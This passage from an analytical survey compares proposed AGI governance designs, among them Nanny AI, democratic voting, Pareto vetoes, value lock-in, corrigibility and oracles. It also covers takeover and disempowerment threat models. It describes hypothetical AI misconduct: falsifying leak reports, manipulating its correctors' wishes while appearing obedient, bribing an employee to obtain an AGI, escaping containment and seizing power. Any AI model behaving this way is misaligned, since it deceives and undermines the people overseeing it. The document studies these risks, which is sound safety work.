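Extra time is very valuable in this example, but the Nanny provides it too late for four of the five problems. If building a Nanny required solving only one of them, the middle plan would succeed 57% of the time. Goertzel and his critics therefore disagree mostly about how much the two projects have in common.

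Goertzel also expects the Nanny not to become greedy for power. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems tend to seek resources, and Goertzel answered that this applies to AIs competing with others of similar strength. But the Nanny could want more power even without rivals. If it can monitor 99% of the world's laboratories, it has good reason to want access to the other 1%, where someone might be building what it has to prevent.

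In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin agrees that the world probably needs a temporary way to prevent dangerous superintelligence, and that only an AI able to monitor the entire world could provide it. But he points out that Goertzel's Nanny is itself superintelligent and hard to control, so he looks for the simplest and safest system built from narrow AI that could do the job.

A narrow system would be less able to plot against people, but it would also have worse judgement. Suppose it watches ten million researchers, 100 of whom are secretly building a forbidden AI. It catches 99 of them and wrongly accuses one in a thousand of the others, or about 10,000 people. The people running the system would have to investigate these cases and decide whom to stop, so they would hold much of the power that Goertzel gave to the machine.

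### Democratic AI

In Bussmann's Democratic AI, an aligned AGI proposes policies and predicts their results, then carries out only the ones a majority of people vote for. It learns what the majority thinks from the vote, whereas the Nanny has to guess.

Taken literally, "a majority of the people" means more than four billion votes in favour. If 60% of people vote, five in six voters have to vote yes. Counting only the votes cast would make proposals easier to pass, but when turnout was low, a small, determined group could decide for everyone.

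The AI also has great influence over the results because it writes the proposals. Suppose it can afford one project, and the world consists of three equally large groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | Hospitals | Railways | Schools |
| Group B | Railways | Schools | Hospitals |
| Group C | Schools | Hospitals | Railways |

An AI that sets the order of votes can sometimes pick the outcome without lying or miscounting. For example, two-thirds of voters might prefer hospitals to railways, two-thirds railways to schools, and two-thirds schools to hospitals. If the AI puts two of these projects to a vote and then matches the winner against the third, the third always wins. Drawing lots for the order would prevent this, but voters would still depend on the AI's forecasts.

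Majority rule also doesn't protect minorities. If 51% of people voted to take the homes of the other 49%, the AI would carry out the policy.

### A veto for everyone

Pareto Optimal AI gives minorities the strongest possible protection. It models what every person values and acts only if everybody likes the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. Formally, it may take an action *a* only if

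*u*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(0) for every person *i*

where *u*ᵢ(*a*) is how much person *i* likes the outcome of the action, and *u*ᵢ(0) is how much they like the outcome of inaction. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Bussmann's rule is slightly looser, since it also permits changes that make no difference to anyone.

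With eight billion people, the AI would hardly ever be able to act. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of preferring inaction, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

For an action that only one person in a million would object to, the results are:

| Who has a veto | Expected objectors | Chance that the action passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A village of 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
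| A city of 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| A country of 10 million | 10 | 0.005% |
| A world of 8 billion | 8,000 | e^(−8,000) |

The last number has more than 3,400 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. For an action to have an even chance of passing worldwide, each person could have only about a 1 in 11.5 billion chance of objecting.

In reality, people's objections aren't independent. If every possible objector belonged to one religious group, they might all accept the action. But most large projects make somebody worse off. A cure for malaria would put some sellers of mosquito nets out of business, and a few people hate their neighbours enough to want them ill.

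Allowing a few objections would change the result completely. If the AI could act despite up to 80,000 objectors, or 0.001% of humanity, an action with 8,000 expected objectors would almost certainly pass. But 80,000 people could be the whole population of an island that the AI plans to flood, the kind of group the veto is meant to protect.

### Paying the objectors

The AI could instead compensate the people who lose from its actions. If each of the 8,000 objectors would accept £1 million, compensating them would cost £8 billion, or about £1 for every person on Earth. The action and the payments together pass the test if everyone else gains more than the £1 they contribute. In general, when money can make up for every loss and the AI can move money freely, it can satisfy everyone as long as total gains at least equal total losses. It must actually make the payments, because people who lose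 and aren't compensated are still worse off.

Money can't make up for some losses. Someone who thinks a vaccine is sinful may not accept any sum in exchange for letting others have it. Compensation could also encourage people to object. Pretending to object wouldn't work on an AI that knows what people actually value, but parents who expected payments might raise their children to really hate bridges.

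More seriously, the Pareto rule accepts whatever situation exists when the AI starts. In a society with slavery, a single slave owner could veto abolition unless he was paid. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it gave the owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing. The rule would also have required compensating the owners. Yet it would stop the AI from introducing slavery where none existed, so people's freedom could depend on when the AI started.

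It may not even be clear what inaction means. If the AI has run a city's waterworks for ten years, "doing nothing" could mean that it keeps pumping or that it stops. If it means stopping, one person who dislikes the city could cut off the water.

### Values fixed in 1700

Value Lock-in AI has no such trouble acting. It keeps spreading the values of 2027 across the universe even after people realize those values were mistaken.

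This scenario is alarming because an AI that locked in the prevailing values of 1700 might still be enforcing them today. In that year, European powers were shipping enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, Scottish law punished witchcraft with death, and no country let all adults vote. The AI would also have preserved some good rules, since people already condemned murder and the neglect of children.

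Some people already knew slavery was wrong in 1688, when a group of Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against it. Their side eventually won the argument, but it couldn't have if an AI had settled the question in favour of the majority in 1700.

The test doesn't show which values of 2027 are wrong, and people in 2027 will have no settled view on many questions that matter later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists digital beings worthy of moral consideration among the coming challenges. An AI that could only apply the values of 2027 might treat such beings as equipment forever.

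There is still a good case for locking in a few things, such as a ban on genocide, slavery and torture. We can be much more certain that these are wrong than that any particular picture of the good life is right, and a ban leaves people free to live in many different ways. Without a ban, even a small risk of relapse adds up. A civilization with a 0.1% chance each year of bringing slavery back has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand years.

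Constitutions already do something similar. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 bars amendments that affect the principle of human dignity, though the German people could still adopt a new constitution. Davis's minimum standard, based on what admirable dead people would have condemned, could serve the same purpose for an AI.

But someone has to decide what goes on the list. Many lawmakers in 1700 would have included blasphemy, and people today would disagree about whether to include abortion or killing animals for food. Wording matters too, because a permanent ban on torturing "human beings" might not protect digital minds. It would be safer to lock in only what nearly everyone agrees on, and to let a very large majority extend the protection to others later.

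### Correcting a cleverer machine

Transparent Corrigible AI avoids lock-in because people can see its plans and keep changing its goal until they are very happy with the result.

Bussmann calls that result a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it, though a large one might. People might perfect an AI that keeps everyone safe and entertained, and never discover that they would have preferred a more demanding life.

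A harder question is whether people can keep correcting an AI that has become more capable than they are. Davis thought engineers could easily make a reliable off-switch by hiding a device inside the machine that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. This might work for a robot that doesn't know where the device is, but not for an AI with copies on other computers. It also wouldn't help if nobody saw a reason to send the signal.

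Suppose an AI has a dangerous fault and its correctors have a 50% chance of noticing it in each round. After ten rounds, they have a 99.9% chance of having found it. Now suppose the AI becomes more capable after every round, so that their chance of noticing the fault halves each time, from 50% to 25%, then 12.5% and so on. After ten rounds, they have a 71% chance of having found it, and that figure stays at 71% even if they continue forever. It would therefore be much better to make most of the corrections while the AI is still weak, and to hold its capability steady in the meantime.

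Transparency would slow the decline, especially if people used simpler AIs they already trusted to help them read the plans. But a plan can be open and still too complicated to judge. Goertzel compares the Nanny watching over human inventors to a friendly, intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. He meant to show how easily the Nanny would spot a dangerous invention, but the comparison also suggests that we would be bad at finding mistakes in the Nanny's work.

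An AI more capable than people could still accept their correction, if its makers had managed to give it that disposition. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does and still stops if the patient withdraws consent. Beyond some level of capability, however, people could no longer force the AI to stop, so correction would depend on its continued willingness. They would also have to watch for subtler influence, because an AI could obey every correction and still get its way by shaping what the people correcting it want.

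### Risks

Stagnation is the most obvious danger of a gatekeeper, and of a Pareto rule that leaves the AI almost unable to act. About 60 million people die every year. If a gatekeeper delayed a cure for ageing and disease by a century, billions of people who would otherwise have lived might die. Goertzel's Nanny is better in this respect because it is itself supposed to abolish disease. Goertzel considered the complaint that people might find a safe superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180. He answered that they would stay alive and have a pretty good time, which is reasonable if the Nanny works.

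An error could also become permanent. Goertzel imagined someone noticing a fatal flaw in the Nanny shortly after its launch, too late to undo it, and his only answer was "Oops." Telling the Nanny to be open-minded about its goals might help, but he conceded that it could misunderstand that instruction too. Under Democratic AI, another vote can reverse a bad policy if the damage is reversible, and people can change the goal of Transparent Corrigible AI for as long as correction works. In the other scenarios, people have no dependable way to change the mandate.

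All of them therefore depend heavily on whoever writes the mandate, even if that person is honest and doesn't use the AI to seize power. For example, Goertzel's rule forbids acts that a "strong majority" would oppose. If that means two-thirds, the Nanny may do things that 60% of people oppose, and if it means 90%, the Nanny may do things that 85% oppose. A programmer who raised the threshold to make the majority sound more impressive would give people less protection.

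The writers could also add a secret instruction to obey only them. Goertzel first answered that they would have good reason not to, because others might suspect the instruction, capture them and torture them for the password. His more useful recommendation was to develop the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process, which would make a secret instruction harder to hide. The participants would still have to agree on what the Nanny may do, and later generations would have to live with their compromise.

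## How the scenarios differ in risk

A badly written mandate for a ruling AI could bind people for centuries, but someone who gets a bad answer from an oracle can ignore it. Differences like this make up a scenario's risk profile, meaning the ways it can go wrong, how likely and how bad each of them is, and whether people can undo it. In outline, the main scenarios compare as follows:

| Scenario | Capability assumed | What control rests on | Likeliest failure | Who gains power if it works | Can people undo a failure? |
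| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of Intelligence | Narrow AI only | Nobody can design AGI | Someone finds a design after all | Owners of chips, data centres and the best models | Not the discovery itself |
| Tool AI | Anything up to superintelligence | A person decides whether to act | People let it act by itself | People who can afford the tool and use it well | Usually, while people still make the decisions |
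| Oracle AI | AGI or more | Limits on its answers and rewards | People act on an answer they can't check | Its developers, who ask first | Often, unless someone lets it out |
| Genie AI | AGI or more | It waits for commands | It carries out a careless or malicious command | Whoever gives the commands | Only if the damage is reversible and someone notices it |
| Personal Assistant AI | Superintelligence | Laws, and assistants that check one another | Many assistants share a blind spot | Providers, and people with the strongest assistants | With difficulty, because people depend on them |
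| Sandboxed Virtual World AI | AGI | A sealed world, and care over what people copy | People copy something harmful | Whoever chooses what to copy | Often for a product, rarely for a belief |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI | Superintelligence | The AI's goal | It misjudges what people would want | The AI, on humanity's behalf | Almost certainly not after launch |
| Narrower mandates | AGI or more | The wording, sometimes with votes, vetoes or corrections | The mandate allows something its writers didn't foresee | The AI and the writers of its mandate | Only where people can still outvote or correct the AI |

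The most likely failures listed in the table are judgements, since nobody has built most of these systems or counted how often they fail. Whether people can undo a failure depends largely on how many people stand between the AI and the damage. Somebody gains power in every row, which is easy to overlook because the power column describes what happens when nothing malfunctions.

Lack of Intelligence is the only row without AGI, but it could still be dangerous. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being general or reaching human level. They add that safe and powerful AI could help prevent other catastrophes, so a world that never gets AGI might miss some protection.

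### Four sources of harm

Harm could come from an AI that pursues the wrong thing, from people who misuse an AI that obeys them, from many systems that together produce a result nobody chose, or from a mistaken choice that people make permanent. All four could happen to the water supply of one dry region:

- The water company tells its AI to reduce the number of reported leaks, and the AI falsifies the reports.
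- The governor tells the AI to cut off a town that voted against him, and it does.
- Every farmer's AI pumps a little more groundwater than it did last year, and the wells run dry.
- The region has an AI share out the water by a rule that nobody can change, and the rule still favours cotton a century after the last cotton farm closed.

An AI that did what its users wanted would prevent only the false reports. It would make the governor more dangerous, because a less obedient AI might have refused. It wouldn't save the wells, since every farmer's AI is already doing what its owner asked. The stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 was a milder case of automatic systems doing harm together. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) cites a finding that rapid automated trading contributed to it.

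Permanence can make any of the other harms much worse, but a permanent mistake doesn't have to kill anyone. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough, because humanity could survive and still fall far short of what is possible. By that standard, Value Lock-in AI could be a terrible loss even if everyone were healthy and rich.

### Who intends to kill

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only the worst outcome, the killing of all or nearly all humans. It classifies these events by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. An event that fits several categories goes into whichever comes first in the table below. An attack that kills nearly everyone counts as intentional even if the attackers meant to kill only some people.

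Critch and Tsimerman tell one story for each category. Most of them have a rough counterpart among the eight futures in *60+ Possible Futures* in which AGI arrives and humans die:

| Who intends to kill? | Critch and Tsimerman's story | Closest of Bussmann's futures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farms, and people starve | Multiple Competing AIs |
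| A state | Automated drone fleets answer each violation of a border with a larger attack | Terminator AI |
| An institution | A robotics company at war with its government releases a germ and keeps the vaccine | Bad human actor, if the actor is a company |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse in simulated worlds until their plan works | Bad human actor |
| An AI | An AI that runs social media content obtains a copy of an AGI, and the two take over | Self-preserving AI, Earth Loving AI |

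Bussmann's other three futures, two about paperclips and one about pure pleasure, also belong in the last row if turning people into raw material counts as intending to kill them. An AI would then be the killer in five of his eight futures, compared with only one of Critch and Tsimerman's five categories. Neither count measures probability, but someone who had read only Bussmann's list might pay too little attention to generals and terrorists.

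The categories matter because they call for different remedies. Checking who uses an AI might stop the terrorists but not the starvation, since nobody in that story intends to kill anyone. Perfectly aligned drones would still carry out the generals' orders. The drone war doesn't require AGI, so it could happen under Lack of Intelligence. The terrorists' simulated world is dangerous even if nothing inside it escapes, because it lets them correct their mistakes before they attack.

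Critch and Tsimerman leave out every future in which most people stay alive, however badly they live. That excludes most dictatorships.

### Seizing power

In three of Bussmann's futures, a few people use AGI to take control of everyone else. In Powergrab with AI, a company or another small group does this. In US Government AI, a race with China leads the American government to nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic. The government then effectively rules the world, and American values spread through the universe. In Chinese Government AI, China wins the race and turns AGI into a weapon, and the values of its Communist Party spread instead.

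Alignment wouldn't prevent any of these scenarios, because each depends on an AI that serves its controllers well. The harm comes from misuse, and it becomes permanent if nobody can remove the rulers. Even a government that perfectly represented its own citizens would leave most of humanity without a say, since about 4% of the world's people live in the United States and 17% in China.

Several of the designs could concentrate power in the hands of a few people. An oracle's developers could ask it how to win a war, a genie's owner could order it to win one, and a mandate's writers could include a secret instruction to obey them. Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a slower way, in which automation keeps moving wealth and power to the owners of AGIs without a coup.

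AI could also make a new ruler very hard to remove. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services with people, who can let the government fall. A ruler with an AI police force would face much less of that risk. An AI could also keep enforcing a dictator's orders after the dictator's death.

Every competitor can argue that it means well and should take power before a worse group does. A single ruler could at least end the race, but if five groups each believe that the world would be safest in their hands alone, at least four are wrong, and all five have a reason to hurry.

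### The same fault in an oracle and a sovereign

Two machines can be equally likely to have the wrong goal and still be very different in risk. The following numbers are only an illustration:

| | Oracle | Sovereign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that it is misaligned | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that misalignment leads to disaster | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of disaster | 2% | 16% |

The oracle is eight times safer, although its makers were no better at alignment, because people catch most of its bad answers.

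This advantage depends on how people use the oracle. If they start routinely following its advice without checking, and the 10% rises to 60%, the chance of disaster rises to 12%. People might also build more oracles because they seem safer. Eight independent oracles, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, have a 15% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.98⁸).

The table also leaves out misuse, which Bostrom thought a well-designed sovereign could protect against better than an oracle. If the oracle carried a separate 15% chance of disastrous misuse, its total risk would be about 17%, slightly higher than the sovereign's 16%.

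### A hundred careful developers

The number of developers matters for containment as well. As another illustration, suppose that each developer has a 1% chance per year of a containment failure and that these failures are independent. Among *n* developers, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Developers | At least one failure in a year | At least one failure in ten years |
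| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | More than 99.99% |

If 100 developers each average one failure a century, at least one failure is more likely than not in any given year. To bring that annual risk down to 1%, the same as for a single such developer, each would have to reduce its own to about 0.01%.

Some containment failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are not catastrophic. If only one failure in a thousand were catastrophic, 100 developers would have about a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, though the proportion of failures that are catastrophic would probably rise as AI became more capable. The failures might not be independent. If all 100 developers used the same containment software, failures would be rarer, but one flaw could affect every developer in the same week.

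Competition discourages caution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, describes developers who worry about catastrophe but race anyway as "stuck in a collective action problem". Suppose ten developers each have a 5% yearly chance of causing a disaster if they hurry and a 1% chance if they take their time. If all ten hurry, the total yearly risk is 40%. If only one slows down, it loses customers to the other nine, and the total risk falls only to 38%. If all ten slow down, the risk falls to 10%. Each developer might therefore hurry even if it would prefer that all ten slow down.

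Businesses and governments that use AI are under similar pressure. They may cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries.

One developer's restraint does little to protect anyone from other developers' AIs, which is a serious objection to relying on containment. A company could keep its oracle perfectly contained for years, and everyone could still die because a competitor launched a misaligned sovereign. Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that a solution has to make nearly all AGIs safe, or stop the unsafe ones from doing serious harm.

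Defenders of containment reply that it only has to last until people find something better. A contained AI could help them discover a reliable alignment method or a way to verify a treaty. This reply is stronger the further ahead the careful developer is. If its oracle has a 10% chance each month of producing a solution that people can check, a six-month lead gives a 47% chance of finding one in time, and a two-year lead gives 92%.

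The developer would then need everyone else to adopt the solution. If persuasion failed, the developer might be tempted to use the oracle against those who refused. Even if its motives were excellent, a plan to stop all its competitors with the world's only oracle would look to outsiders a lot like the Powergrab with AI scenario.

### How one scenario turns into another

An oracle can become a genie without any change to the machine if people start carrying out its answers automatically. Suppose a hospital's oracle recommends drug doses and a doctor approves each one. The doctor changes ten of 5,000 recommendations. The hospital decides the doctor's review is a waste of time and connects the oracle directly to the pumps, even though those ten changes may have saved ten patients.

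The doctor may have stopped being much of a check before then. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions from an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Tools change as people give them permissions, as language models did when developers made them into agents. Bengio and colleagues distinguish what an AI can reach, what it may do, and how critical the systems around it are. A budgeting tool might start with access to a city's accounts, later get permission to pay routine bills, and eventually pay for the power station's fuel. Three managers could take these steps in different years without any of them deciding to let an AI run part of the city.

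Even a strict rule may not prevent such changes. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about killing by AI, society lets AGIs act freely only inside special facilities, where everyone they deal with has consented. The AGIs end up running companies anyway, because employees carry their instructions outside. The rule is looser for narrow AI, and a supposedly narrow system outside the facilities bribes and frightens an employee into handing over an AGI.

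Changing back is harder, because the hospital can disconnect its oracle only if the doctors still know how to work out the doses. Bengio and colleagues describe a clinical study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. A low estimate of an oracle's risk therefore holds only while people keep using it as an oracle.

### Losing control without a breakout

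People could also lose control even if no AI escapes, deceives anyone or tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They observe that governments and markets serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because governments and markets depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A state funded by taxes has a reason to educate its citizens, and a ruler who needs soldiers has a reason not to anger their families.

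Rulers have less reason to serve their people if AI does the work, produces the tax revenue and protects the government. Competition can bring this about without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers worries about a neighbour whose AI reacts faster. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems won't be enough, because this can happen even if each AI does exactly what its users ask. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect AGIs that begin as obedient tools to make more and more of the decisions, until they are very hard to replace.

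Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state tried to protect people from the market by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Something similar happens in some countries where the government is funded by oil revenue and can be less attentive to the public. AI companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying for lower taxes.

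At first people might only lose influence relative to AI, while growing richer. If they receive 60% of all income, and their income then grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 20%, after 30 years they will be 2.4 times as rich but their share will have fallen to 0.6%. They might then be outbid for farmland that is wanted for data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call it absolute disempowerment when people struggle to meet their basic needs. By that point strikes, boycotts and elections would have lost most of their force, so the change could be irreversible.

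*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. On this account, much of the remedy depends on how society adopts AI and whether it provides for people who lose their jobs, rather than on the design of any one machine. No single safeguard in the comparison table would be enough. Personal Assistant AI seems especially exposed to this risk because billions of people would hand decisions to assistants that worked well.

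*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could well interrupt it, since voters might restrict the replacement of workers while their votes still counted. The evidence on jobs is also mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite American and Danish studies that found no effect of AI on overall employment, although other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. The early steps of the argument for gradual scenarios are plausible, but nobody has yet observed the whole process.

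Kulveit and colleagues would welcome such restrictions but expect most of them to only delay people's loss of power. If only a few countries limited AI, the strongest economies might end up being those whose people had lost the most power. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

### What surveys and expert reports can add

Surveys can show how worried experts are, but not which design is safest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports median answers of 5% or 10% to three similar questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A person who says 10% might be thinking of a runaway sovereign, a drone war or a slow loss of influence, and we can't tell which from the number.

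*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) includes some experts' answers to a question about the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI rather than slow harm to society. Another was more worried about unethical corporations, and a third denied that current methods lead to general AI. The comments were selected, so they don't show how common each view is, but they show that experts can have very different scenarios in mind.

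A survey question's assumptions also limit which scenarios its answers apply to. According to the treaty proposal, 38% of respondents in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. AI doesn't reach that level in Lack of Intelligence, so we can't use these answers to judge whether that scenario is safer than the others.

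*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to separating the sources of harm. Researchers asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by centralization of power at 23.5%. Both figures are above the 12.5% expected from random choices, but far from a consensus. The results are a good reason not to worry only about rogue AI, but they cover five years and don't compare the risks of an oracle with those of a genie.

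Bengio and colleagues' analysis of loss of control helps to compare the designs, although they don't estimate how likely each scenario is. In their analysis, an AI would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. Lack of Intelligence limits the capability, though perhaps not enough to prevent every disaster. Tool AI is supposed to lack the propensity, while oracles and sandboxed worlds restrict the opportunity. A sovereign that follows humanity's extrapolated volition has both the capability and the opportunity, so its safety depends entirely on its propensity. By this reasoning, a contained oracle without goals of its own would be safer than an AI with only one of those precautions, because if one failed, the other could still work.

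Their review covers evidence published before December 2025 and concludes that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face came seven months later. It seems to fall short of their definition, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, but it is important evidence that they couldn't have considered. They focus on AI that actively undermines control, and cover passive loss of control only partly, in a separate discussion of human autonomy. Their review is therefore more useful for judging a misaligned sovereign than a world with eight billion obedient assistants.
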